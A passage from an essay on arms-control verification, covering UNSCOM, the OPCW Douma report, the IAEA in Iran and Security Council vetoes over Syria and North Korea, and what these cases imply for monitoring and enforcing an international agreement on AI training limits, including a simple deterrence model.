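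The United States made use of this dependence. Gellman (1999) reported in the *Washington Post* that American technicians had hidden antennas in UNSCOM's own equipment. UNSCOM had cameras at more than 300 Iraqi sites. Inspectors drove out to collect the tapes until March 1996, when UNSCOM began sending the pictures to Baghdad by radio through a chain of relay stations. The technicians who built the stations were intelligence operatives, and the antennas picked up microwave messages between Iraqi commanders and their troops. The messages had little to do with banned weapons. American officials told Gellman that they had considered the risk of discrediting arms inspections and accepted it.

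Gellman's sources were anonymous, and the US government would neither confirm nor deny the operation. Rolf Ekeus, who led UNSCOM until 1997, doubted the story because Iraqi technicians often took the relay stations apart and should have found the antennas. But the government had already confirmed another eavesdropping operation, which UNSCOM knew about and had asked for. According to a press report in Global Policy Forum's archive, former inspector Scott Ritter said that UN staff ran that operation until the United States took it over in March 1998. Arms Control Today's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament* recounts newspaper reports from January 1999 that the operation's results had helped Washington choose targets for the December 1998 air strikes.

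So a monitor with no power over penalties was captured anyway, because its access to Iraq was valuable in itself. The damage is harder to measure. Iraq had stopped inspections in August 1998 and monitoring in October, months before these newspaper reports, so the reports cannot explain the original refusal. They did make UNSCOM harder to defend afterwards. *The Lessons and Legacy of UNSCOM*, the Arms Control Association's interview with the commission's last chairman, Richard Butler, describes in its introduction how such crises shifted attention from Iraq's non-compliance to the commission itself. Inspectors left in December 1998 and did not return for almost four years.

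The review panel, chaired by the Brazilian ambassador Celso Amorim, wanted inspectors to be international civil servants and the monitor to have independent, long-term funding. It also wanted governments to be able to give the monitor intelligence but get none back, and the monitor to keep its public statements factual and leave political judgements to the Council. In December 1999 the Council replaced UNSCOM with the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC), which adopted much of what the panel proposed.

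| | UNSCOM | UNMOVIC |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | Mostly seconded and paid by governments | UN employees on fixed-term contracts |
| Money | Donations and frozen Iraqi assets, then a share of Iraq's oil sales from 1996 | A share of Iraq's oil sales |
| Equipment | Mostly on loan from governments | Mostly its own |
| Satellite images | Supplied and interpreted by governments | Bought commercially, with some help from governments |
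| Analysis | Done by the inspection staff | Done by a separate division |

Independence also had a drawback. An undated US Department of Defense slide, *Weaknesses of UNMOVIC*, predicted that having less American, British and European influence would make UNMOVIC more acceptable internationally but less effective. The slide also warned that Washington might withhold some sensitive intelligence from it. By Carnegie and Carson's argument, a monitor needs governments' trust to receive their secrets, but it also has to keep its distance from them.

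UNMOVIC carried out 731 inspections at 411 sites between November 2002 and March 2003. It reported many unanswered questions but no hidden stockpiles, and US search teams found none after the American-led invasion. This supports UNMOVIC's credibility, but it is weaker evidence about why Iraq let the inspectors in, since a large army was gathering nearby by then. UNMOVIC's top lesson was the need for unity among the Security Council's permanent members. The Washington Institute, a US think tank, likewise saw shaky political support as UNSCOM's weakness. Better staffing and funding made the reports more believable but could not stop a government that had decided on war.

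### The Douma report

On 7 April 2018, dozens of people died in Douma, a rebel-held town near Damascus that Syrian government forces were besieging. The OPCW sent a fact-finding mission with a mandate to establish whether toxic chemicals had been used as a weapon, but not to identify who had used them. In March 2019 the mission reported, without naming a perpetrator, that there were reasonable grounds to believe that a toxic chemical, probably chlorine, had been used.

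Its critics soon cited leaked documents. In one, the OPCW engineer Ian Henderson argued that someone had more likely placed the two gas cylinders found in Douma by hand than dropped them from the air. In another, a second inspector complained that a draft of the mission's interim report misrepresented the evidence. Russia promoted both men's objections at the United Nations as proof that the OPCW had doctored its findings. Director-General Fernando Arias stood by the report and said that the two men had played limited roles and lacked the full evidence. In February 2020, an inquiry he had ordered found that they had breached confidentiality, but because it dealt with the leaks, it could not settle the technical dispute.

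Not naming a culprit gave the mission little protection because everyone could work out what its findings implied. Only the government's side had aircraft over Douma, so deciding whether the cylinders had fallen from the air came close to deciding who was responsible. (The OPCW's separate attribution team blamed the Syrian air force in 2023.) The timing made the mission's position worse, because the United States, Britain and France had bombed Syrian government sites a week after the attack, before the inspectors reached the scene. The mission's findings were therefore also read as a judgment on whether those strikes had been justified.

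The mission might have done better to publish Henderson's assessment itself, alongside the outside experts' calculations and its reasons for preferring those calculations. Russia would probably have rejected the report anyway, but other governments could have compared the two analyses more easily, and there would have been less to leak.

### Iran's accusations after June 2025

Iran made a more serious accusation against the IAEA. Israel attacked Iran after the Board's June 2025 finding. Within a week of the attack, Iran's foreign ministry spokesman, Esmaeil Baqaei, wrote to Grossi that he had made the agency "a partner to this unjust war of aggression" (TRT World, *Iran unleashes fury at IAEA chief*). Baqaei said that Western governments had used a biased report by Grossi to obtain the finding, and that Israel had then used the finding as a pretext.

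Grossi had just said publicly that his agency had no proof of a systematic Iranian effort to build a nuclear weapon. Baqaei replied that this came "too late" and that Grossi had obscured the truth in his report. He accepted the statement as true while calling Grossi biased. This is some evidence that opponents can share a monitor's facts, although Baqaei had an obvious interest in quoting this one.

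Since then, the agency has lost most of its view of Iran's programme. Inspectors have not entered the bombed sites since June 2025, and although they visited the Bushehr power plant in September 2026, the agency's November report listed no access to other facilities, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. Iran declared a new enrichment facility at Isfahan on 12 June 2025, but the attack prevented an inspection due the next day. Inspectors have never seen the plant, and the agency still does not know exactly where it is or whether it contains nuclear material (Libnanews' *Iran* (2026)).

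Iran's officials blame the attackers for the lost monitoring. In August 2026 the head of its atomic energy organisation, Mohammad Eslami, said that inspectors could not visit damaged sites until a protocol for wartime inspections was approved (Press TV, *Iran blocks IAEA inspections of attacked nuclear sites until new protocol established*, 2026). At the agency's Board meeting in November, Iran's ambassador, Reza Najafi, said that blaming Iran reversed cause and effect (Press TV, *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats*, 2026). The four Western governments accused Iran of "stonewalling" at the same meeting (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026).

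Grossi told the Security Council in October that granting access was "Iran's legal obligation" (Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026)). In his November report he was more conciliatory and acknowledged that the attacks had created an "unprecedented situation", but he still demanded access.

None of this shows that the agency wrote its report to prepare an attack. Still, Iran has a practical reason to keep inspectors away from the ruins, because they would learn what had survived and where it was, and an attacker could use that information to choose targets. The IAEA treats such data as confidential, but it reports its main results to the governments on its Board, some of which want Iran's programme stopped by force.

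Iran has also attacked Grossi personally. In June 2026 Baqaei told him to stop making political statements that looked like "electoral campaigning" (Abushamala 2026, *Iran urges nuclear watchdog chief to stop ‘political statements’*). Argentina had nominated Grossi for UN Secretary-General, and any permanent member of the Security Council can veto a candidate for that post. Separating monitoring from enforcement does not remove the incentive to avoid displeasing those members, whether or not it affected anything Grossi wrote.

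### When a finding is almost a penalty

One objection is that if everyone expects a finding to lead to sanctions or bombing, the inspected state will treat the inspectors as part of the punishment, no matter who makes the formal decision. The cases of Iraq and Iran both support this objection.

The objection is largely right about access. A government that expects to be punished on the basis of a report has good reason to obstruct the people writing it, especially if the penalty is certain. The division keeps inspectors from choosing the penalty, but the state will still care what they find.

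The other parts of the argument hold up better. An inspector who expects a report to lead to sanctions may still be tempted to shade it, but cannot set the size of the sanctions or bargain over them, and gains no authority when they are imposed. Governments that reject the enforcement response can still use the monitor's findings. Obstructing inspectors also hurts a state that complies with the agreement, because they can then no longer clear it of false accusations. These benefits matter most when the monitor inspects every party on a fixed timetable, so that most of its reports are clean and nobody can say it chose when to issue an unwelcome one. The June 2025 finding on Iran lacked this advantage because it followed a special report that the Board had requested at the urging of Iran's Western critics.

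### What an AI monitor would need

In *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”*, Brundage argues that an international AI monitor needs two things, access and credibility. He would build credibility through rigorous procedures, professional norms and a very international staff. He also observes that Iran was bombed even though hardly anyone doubted the IAEA's main conclusions about it.

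People would more naturally suspect inspectors of spying in a data centre than at a uranium plant. A nuclear inspector cannot carry off a hall of centrifuges, but the weights of an AI model, the numbers that training produces and that determine how it behaves, are files, and someone who copies them has the model. Inspectors who check that nobody is smuggling weights out on a memory stick, as Brundage proposes, would be close enough to do it themselves. They might also see training methods that a company's competitors would pay for.

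Qualified inspectors would be scarce. UNMOVIC struggled to recruit people who had produced biological or chemical weapons in bulk, because only a few countries had such people. Employees of a small number of companies, mainly in the United States and China, have much of the practical knowledge about training the most capable models. An inspector who owns shares in one of these companies, or hopes to work there again, has divided loyalties, much like an officer on loan to UNSCOM.

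The hardware raises the problem of UNSCOM's relay stations again. American companies design most of the leading AI chips. Brundage points out that one Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, and one Dutch supplier of chipmaking machines, ASML, are so central to production that computing supply chains should be easier to monitor than nuclear ones. For China, the same concentration means that its rival's companies and partners would make the equipment that monitors its data centres. If a chip reported its own activity to the monitor, Chinese engineers would want to know whether it also reported other information or sent data to anyone else.

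Inspectors would also find some facts very hard to establish. Brundage doubts that they could easily tell whether a company had switched off a safety feature that was slowing its research, and he thinks some dangerous changes might take only minutes. Governments have to trust the inspectors' judgement more when they can measure less.

Several safeguards would help, and none of them depends on who imposes the penalties:

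- **Staffing.** The monitor can employ its inspectors directly, recruit from many countries, and make them give up shares in AI companies. It can also require a waiting period before they go to work for one, and bar its director from seeking another international office while in post.
- **Funding.** Member states can pay by a fixed formula, so that no government or company can threaten the budget after an unwelcome report.
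- **Published methods.** The monitor can explain how it estimates computing use and how large the errors are, publish dissenting assessments by its own staff, and still keep each company's data secret. Two teams from rival countries can run the same test on a model separately.
- **Joint inspection of tools.** Engineers from both sides can examine the monitoring devices before anyone installs them.

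To check monitoring devices for tampering, the two sides could draw devices at random from a common batch, take some apart and install the rest. If a manufacturer has tampered with 10 devices in a batch of 200 and engineers dismantle 40, the chance that none of the 10 is among the 40 is about 10 per cent. The engineers would therefore probably catch the manufacturer, provided they recognise tampering when they see it. If the manufacturer had altered only one device, it would be left intact four times out of five, so the monitor should not rely on any single device.

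Krawec (2026) reviewed 24 IAEA tools in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*. She explains that the agency's analysts already check declarations and inspection results against outside information, such as news reports and trade data, so a false declaration has to fit that evidence too. She suggests that AI developers could file hardware inventories confidentially with a central body, which may make them more willing to take part, but this would need an authority with the power to demand the inventories. A public database of announcements, research papers, chip shipments and similar material would not need any government's or company's consent. She concedes that it would miss a great deal, but outsiders could use it to check some of the monitor's claims themselves.

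## What a Security Council veto can block

Once a case reaches the Security Council, a permanent member can veto a penalty or end an investigation by vetoing its renewal. Other governments may not propose either measure if they expect a veto. All of this happened in 2016 and 2017, when the Council dealt with chemical attacks in Syria.

### The investigation of chemical attacks in Syria

In September 2013, weeks after a sarin attack in the suburbs of Damascus, the Council unanimously adopted resolution 2118. It endorsed a US-Russian plan for Syria to join the Chemical Weapons Convention and give up its stockpile. It also decided to impose measures under Chapter VII if Syria used chemical weapons again. The resolution determined that the use of chemical weapons anywhere was a threat to international peace, so the Council had already made the finding that Article 39 requires before it can impose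 such measures. But it had not agreed on a particular penalty, and would have to pass a second resolution to impose one.

An OPCW fact-finding mission later reported that someone had used chlorine in three Syrian villages in 2014, but it had no mandate to say who. In August 2015 all 15 members of the Council voted to create the Joint Investigative Mechanism (JIM), a body of the UN and the OPCW, to identify those responsible. Russia's ambassador, Vitaly Churkin, said that the JIM would help to answer the open question of who had used the weapons, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Unanimously Adopts Resolution 2235 (2015)* (2015). The Council stressed that Syria had to give the investigators full access to any places, people and materials they had reasonable grounds to examine. But the JIM's mandate ran for one year, and only the Council could extend it.

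In 2016 the investigators found that Syrian government forces had used chlorine three times in 2014 and 2015, and that the Islamic State group had used sulfur mustard once. France, the United Kingdom and the United States pushed for sanctions on Syria. Russia's ambassador, Vitaly Churkin, called the findings "unconvincing", and Kimball (2016) reported in *UN Extends Syria CW Investigation* that diplomats expected a Russian veto. The Council did not impose sanctions that year, but in November it unanimously renewed the investigation for another year, with Russia voting in favor.

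The OPCW did not impose a penalty either. On 11 November its Executive Council voted 28 to 4, with 9 abstentions, to condemn Syria's use of chemical weapons. US officials told Arms Control Today that several countries wanted the Security Council, not the OPCW, to decide on punishment. That left the decision to a body where Russia could veto a penalty, which no country can do in the OPCW.

Russia and China vetoed sanctions on Syria that Western governments brought to a vote on 28 February 2017. The draft would have penalised 21 Syrian individuals, organisations and companies and banned helicopter sales to the government, according to the Associated Press' *Russia and China veto UN resolution on Syria sanctions*. It would also have embargoed arms and chemicals intended for use as weapons, according to the Global Centre for the Responsibility to Protect's *UN Security Council Vetoes Undermine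 Accountability for Chemical Weapons Use in Syria* (2017). The draft received nine votes, the minimum needed to pass without a veto.

By the autumn, Russia was blocking the investigation as well.

| Date | Draft resolution | For | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 February 2017 | Sanctions over chemical attacks | 9 | Russia, China, Bolivia | Egypt, Ethiopia, Kazakhstan |
| 24 October 2017 | Extend the JIM by one year | 11 | Russia, Bolivia | China, Kazakhstan |
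| 16 November 2017 | Extend the JIM by one year (new US text) | 11 | Russia, Bolivia | China, Egypt |
| 17 November 2017 | Extend the JIM by 30 days (Japanese text) | 12 | Russia, Bolivia | China |

Before the October vote, Russia proposed adjourning the meeting. Russia could not veto the outcome because the question was procedural, and its proposal lost by eight votes to four (UN News' *Security Council fails to extend mandate of panel*). Two days after the vote, the JIM released its final report, which held the Syrian government responsible for a sarin attack on Khan Shaykhun that April and Islamic State responsible for a mustard attack in September 2016. The vetoes came too late to keep these findings from the public, but they stopped the JIM from investigating any later attack.

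On 16 November the Council also rejected, by seven votes to four, a Bolivian draft to extend the JIM for a year. Russia had first tabled this text and then withdrawn it (UN News, *Security Council again fails to extend panel investigating use of chemical weapons*), so it may have been willing to let the investigation continue on Russia's terms. A government that can let a mandate lapse has a strong position in negotiations about how investigators should work. The Japanese draft failed on the day the mandate expired (UN News, *Security Council fails at fresh attempt to renew panel investigating chemical weapons*).

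The one-year limit made the investigation especially vulnerable to a veto. If the JIM's mandate had been open-ended, Russia would have needed a new resolution to close it, and the United States, Britain or France could have vetoed that. But Russia and China might never have voted for an open-ended mandate in 2015. The OPCW's fact-finding mission carried on because it did not need the Council to renew it, and the OPCW later set up its own attribution team.

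### Sanctions on North Korea

The Security Council has also punished a state over many years for its weapons programme. Between 2006 and 2017 it passed ten resolutions on North Korea's nuclear weapons and missiles, as listed by the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team, the group of states that now monitors the sanctions. In 2009 the Council added a panel of eight experts, appointed by the UN Secretary-General, to study how well countries were applying the sanctions.

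China and Russia could have vetoed any of these resolutions and did not. China is North Korea's neighbour and closest partner, so the record until 2017 is good evidence that the Council can act against a state with a powerful friend. But most observers believe that North Korea's nuclear arsenal has grown since the first sanctions in 2006, and in April 2026 Grossi estimated that it had "a few dozen" warheads. The arsenal might have grown faster without the sanctions, but nobody can measure by how much.

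On 26 May 2022, after more North Korean missile tests, the United States proposed tougher sanctions. Thirteen members voted in favour, but China and Russia vetoed the draft. According to DW's *China, Russia veto new UN sanctions on North Korea* (2022), this was the Council's first split on North Korea since it began punishing the country in 2006. Members disagreed about how to respond, but nobody doubted that North Korea had fired the missiles. In the United Nations account of the meeting, China's ambassador pointed to an alternative draft by China and Russia that aimed to ease humanitarian difficulties in North Korea. The US ambassador noted that the Council had unanimously imposed sanctions in 2016 and 2017 after earlier provocations.

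On 28 March 2024 Russia vetoed a one-year extension of the panel of experts monitoring UN sanctions on North Korea. Thirteen members voted to keep the panel and China abstained. Weeks earlier the panel had said it was looking into reports of arms transfers between Russia and North Korea (Bottollier-Depois, *Russian veto ends monitoring of UN’s N.Korea sanctions*, 2024). Russia said the panel focused on "trivial matters". The United States, France, Japan, South Korea and Britain called the veto an attempt to silence investigations into violations by North Korea "and by Russia itself" (Permanent Mission of Japan to the UN, *Joint Statement Following Russia’s Veto of the Mandate Renewal*, 2024). The timing supports their claim but does not prove Russia's motive. In March 2026 the Open Source Centre, a British non-profit, reported that sanctioned Russian ships had carried between 8 and 11 million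 rounds of ammunition from North Korea since mid-2023.

The panel's mandate ended on 30 April 2024, but the sanctions "remain in place" (Associated Press, 2024). China and Russia have argued for easing them, which would require a new resolution that the United States, Britain or France could veto. The voting rule therefore let Russia end the panel's monitoring but not the sanctions, because the sanctions had no end date.

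In October 2024, eleven governments set up the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT) to take over the panel's work. According to 38 North's *The New Face of North Korean Sanctions Monitoring* (2025), the members are Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, South Korea and the United States. They take part voluntarily and do not need the Council's permission. The team's first report, in May 2025, covered North Korea's military cooperation with Russia, a subject Russia had an interest in keeping out of a UN report. Its second, in October 2025, covered North Korea's use of cyber operations and information technology workers to evade the sanctions.

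The MSMT has restored part of the monitoring, but it lacks the panel's standing. Its members are the United States and countries allied or friendly with it, whereas the old panel included Russian and Chinese experts. Security Council Report's *May 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026) reports that some Council members seem to feel the MSMT lacks the authority of a body with a Council mandate, and suggests that it take in more countries and explain more openly how it works. Daily Maverick's *North Korea condemns multilateral sanction monitoring activity, KCNA says* reported that North Korea has called the MSMT's activities "illegal", but North Korea would probably object to any monitor. The doubts on the Council matter more, because a report from one side is less likely to persuade governments that haven't taken a side.

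### Proposals that never reach a vote

Recorded vetoes are only part of the veto's effect. Governments often do not submit a draft resolution because they expect a permanent member to veto it, which diplomats call the "pocket veto" or "hidden veto". Security Council Report notes that such cases are difficult to document, and argues in its 2026 study of the veto that decisions the Council does not make because of a veto or the threat of one also shape global security.

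In June 2011, France, Germany, Portugal and Britain circulated a draft resolution condemning Syria's repression of protesters. They withdrew it after China and Russia threatened to veto it, according to Crail in *IAEA Sends Syria Nuclear Case to UN*.

On 9 June, a day after the four governments circulated that draft, the IAEA Board found Syria in non-compliance and referred it to the Council over a building at Dair al Zour that Israel had bombed in September 2007. After a three-year investigation, the agency had concluded that the building "was very likely a nuclear reactor", which Syria should have declared. The Board voted 17 to 6 for the referral, with 11 abstentions. China and Russia voted against it. The UN Secretary-General passed the Board's resolution and the agency's report to the Council a week later, but the Council adopted no measure.

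A resolution might well have failed even if no country had a veto. Russia argued that the site no longer existed and so could not threaten international peace. A diplomat from a country that had abstained called the legal basis "fragile", because the agency had concluded only that the site was very likely a reactor and had relied partly on intelligence from other countries. Brazil, India and South Africa, which then held elected seats on the Security Council, also abstained at the IAEA. If these three countries, Russia and China had withheld their support at the Security Council too, a resolution would have needed nine votes from the other ten members.

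An expected veto can hide how much support a proposal has. If Russia or China is going to block the draft anyway, governments that doubt the evidence do not have to say so, and sponsors have little reason to spend months persuading them. Outsiders then cannot easily tell whether the proposal failed because one permanent member protected the accused state or because most of the Council was unconvinced. After the 2026 referral of Iran, the Associated Press, in a report carried by CTV News, considered UN penalties unlikely because Russia and China could veto them.

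### When a member has to abstain

The duty to abstain in Article 27(3) of the UN Charter is narrow. Security Council Report's *In Hindsight* (2014) explains that it applies only if all of these conditions hold:

- the decision is not procedural
- it falls under Chapter VI, on peaceful settlement, or Article 52(3), on settling local disputes through regional organisations
- there is a dispute
- the Council member is a party to it

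Sanctions do not meet the second condition, because the Council imposes them under Chapter VII. This limit was a compromise among the UN's founders. The United States and Britain wanted parties to a dispute to abstain even from votes on coercive measures, while the Soviet Union opposed any weakening of the veto. The three governments agreed that parties would have to abstain only from votes on peaceful settlement.

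An ally can also avoid the duty to abstain by arguing that it is not a party to the dispute. Council members have discussed whether a state that gives a party substantial military, political or diplomatic support should have to abstain too, but they have not made this a settled rule. So even a stricter reading of Article 27(3) would probably not have stopped Russia from protecting Syria.

Council members have stopped applying the rule even to the parties. They last clearly applied it in 1960, when Argentina did not vote on its complaint about the capture of Adolf Eichmann. On 15 March 2014, Russia vetoed a draft resolution declaring a referendum in Crimea invalid. The draft called for a peaceful resolution of "this dispute", which brought it under Chapter VI, but nobody on the Council said that Russia had to abstain (Sievers and Daws 2017, *Vote on Ukraine/Crimea in context of Article 27(3)*).

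If members revived the rule, it could help with investigations more than with penalties, because Chapter VI also gives the Council power to investigate disputes. This matters for a treaty that has no monitor, such as the Biological Weapons Convention. A country that suspects another of breaking that convention can complain to the Security Council, which may then order an investigation. Russia filed such a complaint in 2022, accusing the United States of running a biological weapons programme in Ukraine. Its draft resolution would have created a commission of all 15 Council members to investigate.

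Only Russia and China voted for the draft on 2 November 2022. The United States, Britain and France voted against it, and the ten elected members abstained, several of them saying that Russia had not provided enough evidence. With only two votes in favour, the draft would have failed even without a veto. But the United States voted on whether to investigate its own conduct, and it could have vetoed the inquiry even if the evidence had been strong and most members had wanted one.

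Reviving the duty to abstain would be difficult because someone would have to decide whether it applied. By long practice, a vote on whether a question is procedural can be vetoed. An accused permanent member could use that veto to block a ruling against it, and even if it had to abstain, its allies among the permanent members could veto the investigation.

### American and Chinese vetoes in an AI agreement

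The United States and China host most of the leading AI developers, and both can veto Security Council resolutions. If a monitor proved that an American company had trained a model far above an agreed compute limit with the US government's knowledge, the Council could sanction the company or the government only if the United States let the resolution pass. China could protect a Chinese company in the same way. Unlike Russia in the Syrian case, these governments would be blocking penalties for conduct on their own territory.

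Council enforcement could still be useful against other countries. If a third government set up a secret training programme, the United States and China might both want to stop it, just as both wanted to restrain North Korea until 2017. The Council can bind every UN member, including countries that never joined the AI agreement. A ban on selling advanced chips to the offender could be effective, because few countries produce them. But any such resolution would need at least nine votes in favour, and Russia, France and Britain would also have to refrain from vetoing it.

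The veto would also protect partners of the permanent members. In an earlier tally by Security Council Report, 14 of the 19 vetoes Russia had cast since 2011 concerned Syria, and all but two of the 14 US vetoes it counted were about Israel and the Palestinians. Security Council Report's *In Hindsight* (2026) reports that the United States vetoed two more drafts on Gaza in 2025.

In AI, commercial ties could create similar protection. An American company might train its largest models in a friendly country with cheap electricity. If the agreement penalized the host country for a violation, the United States would have good reason to veto the penalty to protect the company. A Chinese company could do the same in a country friendly to China. Developers might prefer such countries for training runs close to the limit, although they would also have to consider the host's laws and how easily the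 monitor could inspect.

Whether a country has a protector on the Council can change within a few years. Russia voted for sanctions on North Korea in 2017, but by 2024 it was protecting the country from UN experts. Negotiators of an AI agreement therefore cannot assume that a country without a protector today will still lack one when its case reaches the Council.

This uneven exposure could also discourage other countries from joining. A government with a small AI industry might accept inspections and the risk of sanctions if the largest developers faced the same risk, but it has less reason to if only countries like itself can be punished. States have raised a similar objection to the Biological Weapons Convention, under which parties that are permanent members of the Security Council can block complaints against themselves.

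Even so, there are reasons to keep the veto. The United States and China would probably refuse an agreement that let other governments order sanctions against them. If the Council did order such sanctions, many countries would have to choose between obeying and keeping access to American or Chinese chips, markets and software, and some would not obey. Removing the veto would therefore make a penalty legally possible, but would not by itself make it effective against a country that so many others depend on.

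### What a monitor can publish without the Council

A Security Council veto does not stop an organisation from collecting and publishing evidence if its mandate comes from its own treaty. In April 2026, two years after the panel of experts on North Korea had closed, IAEA Director General Rafael Grossi reported that the country had probably built a new enrichment facility and was more active at other nuclear sites. Russia could not end this reporting with a veto, because the IAEA's Statute does not require the Council to renew the agency's mandate.

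An AI monitor founded by its own treaty could publish its findings without the Security Council's approval. If it confirmed an undeclared training run in the United States, the US could veto UN sanctions, but other governments, companies and the public could still read the report. The treaty would also have to prevent members from vetoing publication within the organisation. If every member had to approve a report, the accused government could block it.

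The monitor would also need a legal right of access that did not depend on the Council. The JIM could rely on a Council decision that obliged Syria to cooperate, but a treaty body can demand only what its members have agreed to. The AI agreement would therefore have to require governments to admit inspectors and to make companies keep records. An accused government could still refuse inspectors access, as Iran has done. The monitor could report the refusal and publish whatever it learned from satellite images, chip sales or electricity use, but that evidence might not be enough to show what a model can do.

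Publishing a monitor's findings can also put some pressure on a government that uses its veto. Since April 2022 the UN General Assembly has had to meet within ten working days of any veto. After the May vetoes, it scheduled a debate on North Korea for 8 June 2022 (Security Council Report, *DPRK (North Korea): Yesterday’s Vote on a Sanctions Resolution*, 2022). The Assembly cannot overturn a veto, and Russia vetoed the renewal of the panel of experts' mandate less than two years later. Still, a detailed report from an AI monitor would make it harder for the United States or China to defend a veto by denying the facts.

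The protection is limited because a government can leave a treaty. If the United States withdrew from the AI agreement, the monitor could keep publishing what it knew about American developers, but it would lose its right to enter their data centres.

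## How much deterrence detection gives when penalties are uncertain

A state may still benefit from breaching an agreement even if a monitor finds, proves and publishes the breach. Fred Charles Iklé, an American strategist at the RAND Corporation, raised this problem in the early years of nuclear arms control. In *After Detection* (1961), he warned that even a very high chance of detection would not deter a government that expected to talk others out of reacting, get around their reaction or live with it.

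His RAND memorandum of the year before, *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960), discusses four possible consequences of getting caught:

- a reaction by world opinion
- a political reaction by the injured country
- military steps by the injured country to restore the position it would have held without the agreement
- military and political measures that go further than that

### A simple condition for compliance

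Let G be what a state gains by cheating, d the chance that the monitor detects it, e the chance that others impose a penalty once they know, and L the loss that the penalty causes. A state that weighs only these things will comply if

G < d × e × L

The right-hand side is the expected loss, the average loss from cheating over many attempts. Suppose cheating brings a gain of 30 and the penalty is a loss of 100, in whatever units the government uses to compare the two.

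| Situation | d | e | Expected loss | Does cheating pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good monitor, certain penalty | 0.9 | 1 | 90 | No |
| Good monitor, unlikely penalty | 0.9 | 0.2 | 18 | Yes |
| Perfect monitor, unlikely penalty | 1 | 0.2 | 20 | Yes |
| Good monitor, unlikely penalty, plus a sure response worth 20 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 36 | No |

With detection at 90 per cent, raising the chance of a penalty from 20 to 30 per cent adds 9 to the expected loss. Keeping that chance at 20 per cent and raising detection to 100 per cent adds only 2. If detection stays at 90 per cent, this state complies only when the chance of a penalty is above one in three. If the penalty were certain, detecting 31 per cent of violations would be enough.

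The sure response in the last row is an action other states take whenever the monitor detects a breach, whether or not the main penalty follows. The expected loss is then 0.9 × (0.2 × 100 + 20), or 36, and any sure response worth more than about 13 would be enough to deter the breach. Restoring the military position, the third item on Iklé's list, is a natural candidate because the injured country does it for its own benefit and can act without a vote by others. If China learned that an American company had broken a joint limit on training runs, it could let its own companies exceed the limit too. But this would hurt the United States little if it expected to win an open race, and it would end the restraint that the agreement was meant to provide.

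Wrong accusations also weaken deterrence, because a state that may be punished anyway has less reason to comply. If f is the chance that the monitor accuses a state that complies, the condition for deterrence becomes G < (d − f) × e × L. If every accusation by the three imaginary monitors compared earlier brings a penalty of 100, cheating raises a state's expected penalty by 85 under the honest monitor (90 less 5), by 65 under the one that wants penalties, and by 39 under the one that fears them. If only four accusations in ten bring a penalty, those figures fall to 34, 26 and about 16, and only the honest monitor still deters a state that would gain 30 by cheating.

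A detection rate of 90 per cent would be ambitious for AI. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, judge that states could not verify rules about computations in data centres today, but could after five years of serious effort. One scheme would need special verification hardware inside the data centres, and a separate data centre that both sides had checked and could trust with confidential calculations. Suppose this work raised the chance of detection from 30 to 90 per cent. The expected loss would rise from 30 to 90 if detection always led to a penalty, but only from 6 to 18 if it led to one a fifth of the time, and in that case the state in the example would still cheat.

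The condition leaves out a lot. Governments have to guess d, e and L, so an optimistic leader may cheat where a cautious one would not. The people who decide may also escape most of the loss, as rulers under sanctions often do.

The four quantities also depend on one another. A heavier penalty usually places a greater burden on the governments imposing it, so they are less willing to impose it. If doubling L to 200 halves e to 0.1, the expected loss stays at 18. Monitoring can also reduce the gain from evasion. A developer that had to conceal a training run might have to split it among small sites and accept a slower or weaker model. For this reason, *Deterrence of Arms Control Treaty Evasion by Suspect Site Inspections* (1989), an American report on short-notice inspections, considers how inspections affect both the chance of detection and the value of evasion to the evader.

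### When the penalty comes late

The condition also leaves out any delay between the gain and the loss. The IAEA Board referred Iran's case to the Security Council almost 15 months after its June 2025 finding, and the referral itself did not impose a penalty.

AI systems can change a great deal in that time. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tracks the length of task that a model completes half of the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. *Time Horizon 1.1*, which METR published in January 2026, found that this length had doubled every 89 days since 2024. Later estimates of the doubling time are somewhat longer. The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, gives 4.2 months for a stricter version of METR's measure, requiring success 80 per cent of the time. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June,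 gives roughly four months.

At four months per doubling, the delay over Iran would cover nearly four doublings. If the best systems could handle one-hour tasks when the monitor reported a breach, the best ones could handle tasks of about 13 hours by the time the case reached the Council. The delay would cover five doublings at METR's figure of 89 days per doubling, and two at the slower pace of about seven months it measured for 2019 to 2025. The recent pace is hard to confirm because METR considers values above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and the strongest models had reached that level by spring 2026.

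Task length does not measure danger. A model that can do two days of bookkeeping without help may threaten nobody, while a short answer about how to make a pathogen more contagious could do great harm. The trend also comes from a period without an international limit on training. Under an agreement that most developers kept, the violator might advance more slowly, since it would have fewer competitors to learn from and would have to hide its chips. The comparison still shows that a procedure built for uranium enrichment could take longer than several generations of AI models.

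The condition can account for delay by including all the gain that builds up before the penalty stops the violation. Suppose the violator gains 2 units a month. After 15 months it has gained 30, as in the earlier example, which is still less than an expected penalty of 90. The gain would take 45 months to reach 90. But if the monthly gain starts at 2 and doubles every four months, the total reaches 90 after 13 months and about 132 after 15. The violator would then gain more than it expected to lose, even though the penalty was certain to follow detection. Nobody knows whether the gains from a forbidden training run would grow like this. They might if the developer used the first model to speed up work on the next, or they might level off once rivals caught up.

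Enforcement can come late when a violation does little harm in the meantime and can be undone. The National Institute for Public Policy's *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements* includes the case of a large Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, whose location violated the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. American satellites found it in 1983, but the Soviet government did not admit the violation until 1989. The delay did limited damage because the radar was still unfinished and Moscow could undo the breach by demolishing it. An AI training run, by contrast, may be over in three months. After that, an order to destroy the model works only if inspectors can find every copy, and it does nothing about successors that the developer has trained with the model's help.

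### Accidental and deliberate breaches

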